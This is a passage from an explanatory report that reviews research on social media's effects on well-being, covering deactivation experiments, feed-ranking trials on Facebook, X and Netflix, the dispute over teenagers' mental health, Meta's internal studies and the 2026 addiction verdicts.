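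An earlier experiment suggested that people who leave Facebook use the freed time in healthier ways. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019), researchers offered a randomly chosen group of Facebook users $102 to deactivate for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivating freed an hour a day. People reported spending more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and less time on other online activities. Their well-being improved by 0.09 SD. The extra time offline might explain why this effect is larger than the one in 2020, but the 2018 time-use figures are self-reported, which makes them less reliable than tracked data. The two studies also used different questions and control groups.

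The improvement in 2018 appeared in survey answers about happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. When the researchers asked about well-being in short daily text messages, the effect was positive but not statistically significant. They also found little evidence that Facebook was better for people who commented a lot than for people who only scrolled, a distinction on which Facebook had based its redesign earlier that year.

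The people who left also spent 15 percent less time on news, and their knowledge of current events fell by 0.19 SD, a loss that a mood index doesn't measure. Their views on policy became less polarized, by 0.16 SD on an overall index, but their affective polarization (dislike of the other party) did not fall significantly. On a hedonist view of well-being, leaving made these people slightly better off. If knowledge is good for people whether or not they enjoy it, it is less clear that they were better off, because their loss of knowledge was twice as large in SD as their gain in mood.

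### When Facebook arrived for everyone at once

Someone who quits Facebook on their own still lives among people who use it. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied the platform's effect on whole communities by comparing US colleges that got Facebook earlier with those that got it later in 2004 and 2005. Allcott and colleagues report that this study found Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly 40 percent more than the effect of leaving estimated in the later experiment.

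The difference might be due to other students' use, or to the colleges study covering only students. Facebook was also a very different product then, with less than a hundredth as many users as it has now and no news feed, so a ranked feed can't have caused the harm. The cause, perhaps comparison with other students, didn't require optimizing posts for each person.

### Smaller trials and null results

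Many smaller trials have asked people to quit or limit social media, and reviewers who pooled the results disagree. The figures below are in g, the difference between groups in standard deviations.

| Pooled analysis | Trials | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 | 5,544 | Well-being improved, g = 0.17 |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 | 7,160 | Depression improved, g = 0.22; well-being improved, g = 0.36 |
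| Lemahieu and colleagues | 10 | 4,674 | No significant change in mood or life satisfaction |

Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, combined trials of quitting and of cutting back, and concluded that the support for restriction was weak because the effect was so small. The 2026 preprint *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* gives a more optimistic estimate, that a short worldwide reduction in use could plausibly relieve 17.5 percent of cases of depressive symptoms. This estimate extrapolates a long way from trials that mostly lasted one to three weeks and involved people of college age, and whose results varied widely.

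*The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (Lemahieu, Vander Zwalmen et al., 2025) included only trials in which people gave up social media completely. Petrova reports in *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* (2026) that longer breaks worked no better than short ones, and that in many trials people sneaked back onto social media. She argues that the benefit must be very weak if it did not appear even among people who expected one.

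Small trials could miss an effect as small as the one in the 2020 experiment. Without information about people's earlier mood, researchers would need about 8,700 participants, split into two equal groups, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 SD. None of the three analyses has that many. In the 2020 experiment, 31,282 people completed the final survey, more than four times as many as in the largest pool.

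Estimates from small trials can also be exaggerated, and striking results are easier to publish. Among seven earlier experiments on leaving for at least a week, the largest effect (0.47 SD) came from one of the smallest samples, with 140 people. The precision-weighted average of the seven was 0.11 SD. The large experiments are a better guide to the average effect of leaving a single platform, which was between 0.04 and 0.09 SD in those studies.

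Some trials have failed to reduce use by much. Researchers at Carleton University in Canada tried to replicate a 2018 experiment in which students who limited three apps to 10 minutes each a day became less lonely. According to *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026), they found no improvement in four experiments with more than 870 young adults. In the first three, people assigned a limit of 30 minutes cut their use by only about 12 to 29 minutes a day, from nearly three hours. Only 10 percent of those who provided later data kept to the limit, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* (2026). These experiments are good evidence against telling young adults to use their phones less, but poor evidence about what would happen if they did.

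Nearly all of this research comes from rich Western countries. *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries reduce their social media use for two weeks. So far, the team has reported only pilot experiments, with 894 people in three countries.

### Using more than one wants

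After the 2018 experiment, about 80 percent of the people paid to leave Facebook agreed that leaving had been good for them. Several weeks later, the group as a whole was still using the app 22 percent less than the control group. If they were better off with less Facebook, why had they not cut back before they were paid to?

Economists explain such behaviour as a combination of habit formation and a self-control problem, their term for the conflict between impulse and reflection. Habit formation means that using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow. This can be harmless, as when someone learns to enjoy an instrument. But when the person also has a self-control problem, each lapse strengthens the habit and makes the next lapse more likely.

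*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment that measured the two separately. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the researchers together call social media.

To measure habit, researchers paid a random group of people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. Six weeks after the payments stopped, this group still spent 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that the earlier cut had weakened the habit.

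To measure self-control, the researchers let another random group set daily limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and software blocked the app once people reached their limit. Someone without a self-control problem wouldn't need this, because they could just stop. But 89 percent of the group set limits without being paid to, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average they would have paid $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. In the Carleton trials, by contrast, researchers chose the limit and participants had to enforce it themselves.

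From these results and an economic model, the researchers estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31 percent of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. This excess use corresponds roughly to the unwanted items in the model of the impulsive and the reflective self, but the estimate is based on what people did. The excess was less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. Before the experiment, about 42 percent had said they didn't want to change how much they used their phones.

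The 31 percent estimate depends on the model being right. The sample consisted of volunteers, but weighting it to match American adults raised the estimate. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, and think that far fewer would have done so without help. This is consistent with how few users touch the controls on ordinary platforms. Low use of a control may therefore mean that people never found it or thought about it, so a company can't safely infer that they are content. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) add in the original paper, also called *Digital Addiction*, that people seem to pay little attention to habit formation and to be only partly aware of their self-control problems.

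Using less had little effect on well-being. The payments raised it by 0.09 SD, mainly because people could concentrate better and were less distracted. The limits raised it by 0.04 SD, which was not statistically significant. Neither had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

### What the price of an account measures

It is odd that people demand so much money to give up Facebook if they feel slightly better without it. In the 2018 experiment, participants asked for a median of $100 and a mean of $180 to go four weeks without Facebook. Economists usually treat such a price as the benefit a person gets from a product. Across 172 million American users, the mean implies a benefit of $31 billion every four weeks.

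People may misjudge what they would give up by leaving Facebook. To test this, the researchers asked participants how much they would need to be paid for a second four weeks off, both before and after the first four weeks. Among those who had left, the amount fell by up to 14 percent relative to the control group. Some had apparently found life without Facebook better than they expected, or had lost part of the habit. A 14 percent reduction from the mean of $180 still leaves about $155.

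Overuse also takes away some of the benefit, but not most of it. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. Estimates of the yearly benefit to American users from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion.

The prices people state and the mood survey may measure different things. People care about more than their mood, including staying informed and keeping in touch, and a desire theorist would give weight to their choices. But stated prices are easy to influence. Allcott and colleagues leave open which measure should count as the person's good.

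### When people wish that everyone would leave

All these prices are for leaving while everyone else stays. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 US college students how much money they would accept or pay under different assumptions about what other students did. The researchers told participants that they might later have to carry out their choices for real money, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. The table shows the average amounts that each app's users gave for going four weeks without it.

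| Who leaves | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Must be paid $55 | Must be paid $47 |
| The student, while other participants on campus are asked to leave and some do | Must be paid $39 | Must be paid $37 |
| The student and all other participants on campus | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Despite appearances, the first and last rows are consistent, because they compare different things. Suppose a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user. That user would pay $24 for such a campus, so using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24. The same user would have to be paid $55 to be the only one to leave, so being off TikTok while everyone else stays on is worth −24 − 55 = −$79. The user therefore prefers using TikTok to leaving alone, but would most like a campus without it. For Instagram, using the app along with everyone else is worth −$6, and being the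 only one off it is worth −$53.

For this average user, the $55 is the price of avoiding a harm that exists only because other people use TikTok, though the usual method would count it as a benefit that TikTok provides. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), the paper on the experiment, concludes that the standard measure of users' benefit is positive for both apps but becomes negative once the harm to non-users is counted. Counting that harm can make the apparent benefit of an account negative, whereas correcting for overuse and misjudgment only reduces it.

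The researchers asked users who wanted a platform gone why they stayed on it. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76 percent of these Instagram users and 40 percent of these TikTok users. Students who didn't use the apps were even more eager to see them gone, and 83 percent of those not on TikTok would pay for the whole campus to leave it.

People who keep returning to an app may be getting only relief from being left out, so their return is weaker evidence that the app is good for them. Predicting each student's behaviour more accurately wouldn't show whether they wish everyone would leave together, because the app only records what students do while their friends are on it.

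The study's figures leave some doubt about how common that wish is. Judging by their payments, 60 percent of TikTok users would rather have the whole campus off the app for four weeks, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46 percent by payment and 57 percent by statement. Students may want a month's break with their friends without wanting the app to disappear, which could explain the TikTok figures but not the Instagram ones. Instagram users would also pay only $6 on average to have everyone off the app, and fewer than half would pay anything, so the average reflects strong dislike among some students. A University of Oxford summary of the 2026 World Happiness Report states that "most people agree they would be better off" if social media did not exist. The students in this study are too narrow a group to support that claim, and they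 were divided on Instagram.

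## What happened when personalized ranking was removed or replaced

Some experiments isolate the effect of a platform's ranking by keeping people on the platform and changing only how it chooses or orders what they see. Experiments that pay people to leave can't do this. Personalized ordering leads shoppers to buy more and Netflix subscribers to watch more. On social media, replacing the usual ranking has changed how much time people spend on the platform and in some cases slightly softened their feelings about political opponents, but none of the main experiments has shown an improvement in their general well-being.

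### What shoppers and viewers gain from tailoring

*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) analysed a large randomized experiment at the online furniture retailer Wayfair. Some customers saw products in an order tailored to them, while the others all saw the same bestseller list. Customers with tailored rankings searched more and bought more.

A retailer could use personalization against its customers by steering each of them towards whatever earns it the most. To check for this, Donnelly and colleagues modelled how people search and used the model to infer what the retailer was optimizing. The retailer gave some weight to profit, but they estimate that personalization still substantially increased consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its buyer and what the buyer pays. For example, if a bestseller list leads someone to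 a $200 lamp worth $300 to them, and a personalized list leads them to a $200 lamp worth $350, personalization raises their surplus from $100 to $150. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that retailers may favour customers in this way to keep them coming back. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, describe the gains in this experiment as uneven across customers.

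*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender with a simpler one. The estimates come from a model fitted to 35 days of viewing by about two million American subscribers. Netflix varies some recommendations at random, which helped separate the effect of a recommendation from the tastes that prompted it. In the table, engagement means whether a person watches anything on Netflix on a given day.

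| Recommendations | Predicted engagement (current system = 100) |
|---|---|
| Current system | 100 |
| Matrix factorization, Netflix's method ten years earlier | 96 |
| Based on popularity alone | 88 |
| Random titles | 84 |

Recommending titles by popularity alone would therefore reduce this engagement at Netflix by about an eighth. A third of that difference comes from advances since matrix factorization, the method that dominated the Netflix contest. The researchers checked their model against an experiment in which Netflix made certain kinds of titles more prominent for eight groups of about a million people each. The model's predicted shifts in viewing between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

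Much of a recommendation's effect comes from choosing the right person. Recommending a title to an average Netflix user triples the chance that they watch it, but that chance starts out tiny because there are about 7,000 titles available. Zielnicki and colleagues compared people who receive a recommendation with an average person who doesn't. Existing taste explains 51 percent of the difference in viewing, and the basic effect of seeing a recommendation explains 7 percent. The other 42 percent comes from recommendations having more effect on the people Netflix picks for them.

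*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test with 8.6 million Netflix subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix left the recommender unchanged for one group while it continued to improve it for the other. The improvements raised viewing time by 0.37 percent and the number of different titles people played by 1.2 percent. People also watched 1.3 percent more titles for at least half an hour, or to the end if the title was shorter. The average title they played suited them about as well as before, so better tailoring mostly helped them find more titles to watch.

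All three studies infer benefit from choices. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about what subscribers gain, and Uğurel and Yabe list temptation and habit among the reasons that choices are an imperfect guide to welfare. A purchase is better evidence than a view, because buyers spend money and can take time to decide. These results support the claim that personalization helps people find things they will choose, but they are weaker evidence about social feeds, where an angry reply also counts as a choice.

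### Chronological feeds

Before the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months. They published the results in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* Those users spent about 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram. They saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes, including affective polarization, did not measurably change.

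A chronological feed removes both ranking by predicted engagement and the demotion of posts that Facebook's models classify as problematic. Losing the demotion may explain the rise in untrustworthy content. The experiment therefore compared ranking by a mixture of engagement and quality signals with no ranking at all. The fall in time spent is also hard to interpret, since people may have missed posts they wanted or avoided posts they didn't want.

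In YouGov's 2026 poll *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46 percent of Americans said they prefer chronological feeds and 26 percent algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 44 percent preferred algorithmic feeds and 38 percent chronological ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and come to appreciate it, and notes that the preference for chronological order is strongly linked to age. People who already like the algorithm may also use social media more. The poll measured opinions of each type of feed, which may differ from how people would feel after using one for a month.

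In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active X users to the personalized or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Neither feed significantly changed affective polarization. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the personalized one raised engagement and moved opinions on some issues in a conservative direction. Switching the personalized feed off had no comparable effect in the other direction. The researchers think the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then stayed in their chronological feeds. If so, an experiment that switches ranking off can miss effects that ranking has already had.

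*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates the same switch for a whole network of users, based on who had retweeted whom. The debate consistently became less divided into separate camps when everyone had a chronological feed. An experiment that measures each person's attitudes separately wouldn't detect this. But the simulation measures retweeting patterns, so it doesn't show that anyone would like their opponents more.

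### Five alternatives to engagement ranking

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five new rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. They held a competition for ranking algorithms, chose three entries with the help of expert judges, and added two of their own. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and included 9,386 American adults, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' own rankings as a control group.

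Participants installed a browser extension on their computers. When a page loaded, the extension sent the text of the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before participants saw them. The control group's posts went through the same server unchanged, with the same delay. Participants did not know which group they were in.

Two of the rankings moved up "bridging" posts, which show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The affective polarization measure combined people's feelings towards voters of each party with how comfortable they were having friends from each. For experience, people reported whether they had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful there, had a bad experience, or seen content that was bad for the world. For well-being, they rated how often in the past two weeks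 they had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. Effects marked † are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Ranking | Polarization (SD) | Experience (SD) | Well-being (SD) | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves bridging posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Moves bridging posts up and toxic posts down | −0.042† | −0.016 | +0.003 | −0.37† | +0.48† |
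| Replaces political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | +0.013 | −0.46† | +0.36† |
| Replaces political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 | +0.06 | −0.51† |
| Adds news on topics the user reads about | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.016 | −0.38† | +0.19 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.003 | −0.37† | +0.32† |

Together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points, from an average of around 40. Stray and colleagues calculate that this would undo about two and a half years of the average rise in polarization in the United States. People also trusted others in general slightly more. Their support for political violence, empathy with the other party and knowledge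 of the news did not change significantly.

Other experiments found effects of a similar size. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts down the feed on X and found a 2.1-point reduction in polarization after ten days. Ro'ee Levy found a 0.96-point reduction when people subscribed on Facebook to news outlets from the other political side. All five rankings in the Challenge also reduced polarization, although only two of the reductions were significant.

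The evidence that experiences got worse is statistically stronger than the evidence that polarization fell. Based on the published estimates, a fall in polarization at least this large would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time if the rankings had no effect. For the decline in experience, the figure is less than 0.2 percent. The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance, and a strict correction for testing that many would require a figure below 0.5 percent. Only the decline in experience would meet that threshold.

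In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray suggests two reasons for the worse experiences. The team could not refine its rankings with users beforehand, and more news about the other party may be unpleasant. The paper adds that the new posts came from accounts people didn't follow and sometimes replaced posts they valued.

The ranking that added news shows that a feed can be personalized without being optimized for engagement. It matched stories to each person's reading history but drew them only from 95 outlets that independent raters considered reliable, with a balance of left, centre and right. It had the largest estimated effect on polarization, which Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, takes as a sign that personalization needn't make people more hostile to the other side. It also had the worst effect on people's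 reported experience. A hedonist would count that against it, but someone who thinks that seeing reliable news is good for people might accept the worse experience.

People can also prefer a feed that leaves them less well informed. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes a 2026 experiment with 1,000 Americans. They stated their views on six topics, read a feed of three short posts on each, and then stated their views again. One of the five rankings tested selected the posts that people on the reader's political side had approved of most. It led to the most polarized and least accurate beliefs, yet readers rated its posts as more insightful. This ranking was tailored to a political camp rather than to a person, and people read far more than three posts on a real platform.

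### Less use on Facebook and more on X

When the ranking was changed in the Challenge, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Average recorded use was only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook and three on X, so use fell by roughly 7 percent on Facebook and rose by roughly 11 percent on X. The increase on X does not fit the usual assumption that a platform has already tuned its ranking to keep people there as long as possible, so that any other ranking would reduce use.

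These headline figures may not cover all five rankings, because they match the paper's separate results for the two bridging rankings to within a thousandth of a minute on every platform. A simple average of the five effects on X is an increase of 0.13 minutes, less than half the reported figure. On each platform, the five-ranking average has the same sign as the headline figure, but the ranking that chose posts for both parties reduced time on X by half a minute. Whether a company could expect people to stay longer would therefore depend on which ranking it adopted.

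Stray writes that the team doesn't know why X differed. Stafford speculates that X had promoted so much infuriating content that people used it more once they got some relief. That explanation would fit what X's former head of product later said about "ragebait", but the experiment can't test it. In the earlier experiment, hiding toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube made people spend less time there. The bridging rankings only moved posts, and perhaps people accept fewer hostile posts near the top more readily than a feed with gaps.

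### When the recommender learns from the change

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a digital well-being campaign that backfired. Between 1 and 5 a.m., a short-video platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities encouraged people to go to sleep, for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75 percent during the campaign week, and total use rose by 2.18 percent. Use remained higher for weeks after the boost ended.

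The researchers think the recommender had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have watched, and so had collected little evidence of this interest. The campaign supplied that evidence, and afterwards the recommender gave these users more related videos. The rise during the campaign week, before the recommender had learned much from the reminders, suggests that the reminders themselves were appealing.

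The paper describes this learning as a correction that improved the match between users and videos. By the standard of the Netflix studies, it was a success because people found more they wanted to watch. But the platform had intended the campaign to get users to go to bed. Measuring only engagement would have made the result look like a benefit to users, and ending the experiment with the campaign would have missed the weeks of extra use that followed.

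### The gap between leaving a platform and changing its ranking

Leaving Facebook or Instagram improves people's mood a little, but the main experiments on ranking have not found a similar improvement in general well-being. The argument that engagement ranking makes people worse off therefore rests on an inference. The ranking selects angrier posts, angry posts make readers feel bad, and so readers should end up with lower well-being. The Twitter audit supports the first two steps, and Piccardi and colleagues also found that more hostile posts made people sadder and angrier soon after they saw them. But feeling bad for a moment may not change how someone feels about the past two weeks, and nobody has convincingly measured whether it does.

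The Prosocial Ranking Challenge estimated that its new rankings changed well-being by −0.003 SD, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.04 to +0.03. Taken at face value, this makes it unlikely that the new rankings helped people as much as leaving Facebook did in the 2020 experiment. The researchers also asked some participants, within their feeds, whether reading the platform that day had made them angry, sad or disgusted. They again found no significant effect, though few people answered. The effect on well-being did not differ significantly by party, race or sex, so there is no sign that opposite effects in these groups cancelled out in the average.

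However, the extension changed rankings only on computers, while most social media use happens on phones, and participants needed to do only 30 percent of theirs on a computer to qualify. If the extension reached half of a typical participant's use, and any benefit grows in proportion to the share of use reached, the largest benefit consistent with the data would be around 0.07 SD for a change that covered all use. That is more than the effect of leaving Facebook, so on these assumptions the experiment can't rule out that ranking accounts for that entire effect.

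The effect of chronological feeds on mood may be similarly hard to detect. If leaving Facebook improves mood by 0.06 SD, and the benefit comes entirely from spending less time there, cutting time by 20 percent would improve mood by only 0.012 SD. Detecting that would take more than 200,000 participants, whereas the same calculation gives 8,700 for an effect of 0.06 SD. But the benefit might instead come from seeing better posts, and then time spent would not predict its size well.

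The experiments also changed the feeds of only scattered individuals, while their friends, publishers and politicians kept posting in response to the old ranking. Political parties said they had adapted to Facebook's 2018 redesign, so if a whole platform adopted a ranking that rewarded calmer posts, people who post for a living might write more of them. For this reason, Stray expects a platform-wide change to affect polarization more than the experiments did, and the same could be true of well-being. Even within one person's feed, the Challenge mostly rearranged or supplemented posts the platform had already selected, so its rankings added to engagement ranking rather than replacing it.

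Six months should be long enough for people to get used to a new feed, but many participants had less exposure than that. Three of the rankings didn't start on Facebook until 21 October 2024, about a week before the first follow-up survey opened. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, in January 2025. Four of the rankings were meant to reduce polarization and the fifth to inform people about the news, so their failure to make people happier doesn't show that no ranking could.

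There are also good reasons to think ranking has little effect on well-being. Expectations could explain part of the gap between the two kinds of experiment, because participants in the Challenge didn't know whether anything had changed, while people who leave a platform do. Facebook's arrival at American colleges also worsened students' mental health before the site had a ranked feed, and whatever caused that could still be affecting users today, however their feeds are ranked. Companies' own tests, which do cover phones, have typically found only small effects on well-being too, although they also change only some people's feeds.

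A stronger test would change the ranking on phones and computers for everyone in some towns or countries and leave it unchanged in others. Friends would then have the same kind of feed, and local publishers would have a reason to adapt. Only the companies that own the platforms could run this test.

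## Teenagers: the disputed evidence, the lawsuits and the age bans

The experiments on leaving platforms and replacing their rankings mostly studied adults, but the fiercest dispute about social media is over teenagers. Psychologists disagree about whether social media has damaged teenagers' mental health, but courts and governments have already acted. In December 2025, Australia barred under-16s from holding accounts on ten platforms. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child.

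### The evidence for harm

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, made the best-known case in his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation*. He argues that teenagers' social lives moved onto smartphones in the early 2010s, at the cost of sleep, attention and time with friends in person, and that social media hurt girls most. Much of his evidence concerns timing. In a US government survey, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12 percent in 2010 to 29 percent in 2021. In Australia, mental disorders affected 39 percent of people aged 16 to 24 in 2022, up from 26 percent in 2007, according to Cotton and Gleeson (2026), in *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?*

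The pandemic may have added to these figures, but the American rise began years earlier. The timing is still weak evidence of a cause, because it also fits anything else that changed for teenagers in the early 2010s.

Haidt also points to a large British study of people born around 2000, in which girls who used social media for five or more hours a day were about three times as likely to be depressed as girls who didn't use it. He argues that researchers dilute this pattern when they combine girls with boys, or social media with television and other screens. He thinks much of the harm is collective, so a trial that pays individuals to quit could miss the benefit of everyone quitting together.

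### The evidence for doubt

In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, then both at Oxford, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 British and American adolescents. Use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt replied that the correlation between social media use and poor mental health among girls is about 0.15 to 0.20, which would explain 2 to 4 percent. The disagreement is partly about whether to look at all digital technology and all adolescents or at social media and girls, and partly about whether correlations of this size matter.

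Newer research hasn't found a much stronger link. Cotton and Gleeson combined 37 studies of people aged 10 to 24 and found only a very weak link between time on social media and symptoms of anxiety and depression. They suggest that policies that only restrict access may be too narrow. But time is a crude measure, because an hour spent messaging friends counts the same as an hour spent watching videos about dieting.

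Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether social media use or poor mental health came first. In a 2024 review of Haidt's book for *Nature*, Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, argued that any links found in studies that follow teenagers over time suggest that those who already have mental health problems use social media more, or use it differently. Orben and colleagues found signs in 2022 that the influence runs both ways. Among British girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15, heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later, and lower satisfaction also predicted heavier use.

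The result suggests that some ages are more sensitive than others. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes new research in which the age of first use is similarly important, as are parents and schools. But families that delay social media may differ in other ways, so a link with age doesn't by itself show that delay protects mental health.

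Randomized trials avoid this problem, but few have involved teenagers. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, combined 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, which he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that this average mixed breaks of a few days, when people may feel withdrawal, with breaks of several weeks, which tended to help. Later reviews of adult trials also conflict. Orben is now helping to lead a trial in Bradford, England, with around 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15. It restricts social media for whole groups of schoolmates at once, so it could detect the collective benefit that Haidt expects.

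### What an average can hide

If social media raised the depression scores of 5 percent of teenagers by one standard deviation (SD) and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be only 0.05 SD, too small for most trials to detect. If scores follow a bell curve and 50 in every 1,000 teenagers would have severe symptoms without social media, that number would rise to about 60, assuming the affected teenagers were otherwise typical. If every teenager's score rose by 0.05 SD instead, the number would be about 55. The average effect is the same in both cases, but concentrating the harm on a few teenagers causes about twice as many extra severe cases. If social media also slightly lowered the scores of the other 95 percent, the average effect could be zero.

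In 2020, Ina Beyens and colleagues studied whether social media affects teenagers differently by questioning 63 Dutch teenagers on their phones six times a day for a week. After browsing social media without posting, 46 percent tended to feel better, 44 percent felt no different and 10 percent felt worse. The sample was small, and the study measured passing moods rather than mental illness. But the repeated questions let the researchers compare each teenager's answers over time, which a single survey can't do, however large.

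The most useful data would combine repeated questions like these with records of what each person's feed contained, and would cover enough teenagers to include the rare serious cases. Only the companies hold such records for large numbers of people. Meta ran a similar study during the 2023–24 school year, which Reuters reported in October 2025. It asked 1,149 teenagers how they felt about their bodies after using Instagram, then examined what the app had shown them over three months. The 223 who often felt bad about their bodies saw more material that Meta's researchers considered close to eating-disorder content, such as posts that judged people's bodies. It made up 10.5 percent of what they saw, compared with 3.3 percent for the other teenagers.

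The researchers could not tell whether the posts made these teenagers feel bad or whether teenagers who already felt bad sought them out. Personalization could make things worse in either case, because a feed that learns from attention will show more of these posts to anyone who lingers on them. The teenagers most likely to be hurt by the posts may therefore also see the most of them. Measuring total screen time would not have revealed this.

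### Research the companies kept to themselves

Haidt and his allies also rely on internal documents, including those Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. According to a 2019 slide among them, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure came from girls' own opinions, and Meta replied that it applied only to girls who already had such issues. For each of 11 other problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram had helped than said it had made things worse.

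Experiments are better evidence about causes than opinions are, and Meta ran one in 2020, according to a filing by US school districts and other plaintiffs that became public in November 2025. In a project code-named Mercury, the company and the research firm Nielsen studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. The filing alleges that Meta then ended the project and dismissed the results internally as a product of the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee compared staying silent to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. Meta said it ended the project because the method was flawed.

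The plaintiffs' lawyers chose these quotations to support their case. Meta's objection is reasonable in principle, since participants' expectations can influence their answers in any such study. But the 2020 election experiment had the same weakness and found an effect in the same direction. The Mercury result was probably right about the direction. A week-long study couldn't establish how large or lasting the benefit was, but these limitations were reasons to run a better study rather than to stop.

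### What the juries decided

US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have sued over the apps' design, including features such as endless scrolling. In the Los Angeles case, the jury reached its verdict on 25 March 2026 and awarded $6 million (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). In June the judge refused to overturn it, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

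Meta and YouTube both appealed the jury verdict in July. Meta is challenging the jury's conclusion that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported YouTube's appeal a few days later.

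The jury and the psychologists were answering different questions. The jury had to decide whether two companies had harmed one person, and it could be right about her even if the average teenager comes to no harm. Its verdict can't show how many others are like her, and it doesn't separate the effect of personalized ranking from that of features everyone gets, such as notifications and autoplay.

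The day before, a New Mexico jury had found against Meta in a suit that mainly accused it of failing to protect children from sexual exploitation and of misleading the public about children's safety. That verdict is less informative about whether engagement ranking harms teenagers' mental health. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) saw the two verdicts together as the end of technology companies' freedom to "addict and harm children".

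Later cases have so far added little to the evidence. A Florida teenager dropped his suit against Meta days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled with him (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). A settlement may reflect the cost and risk of a trial as much as the strength of a claim. In the autumn, jury selection began in a trial of Meta and Snap (CBS News, *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*).

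### Europe's findings on addictive design

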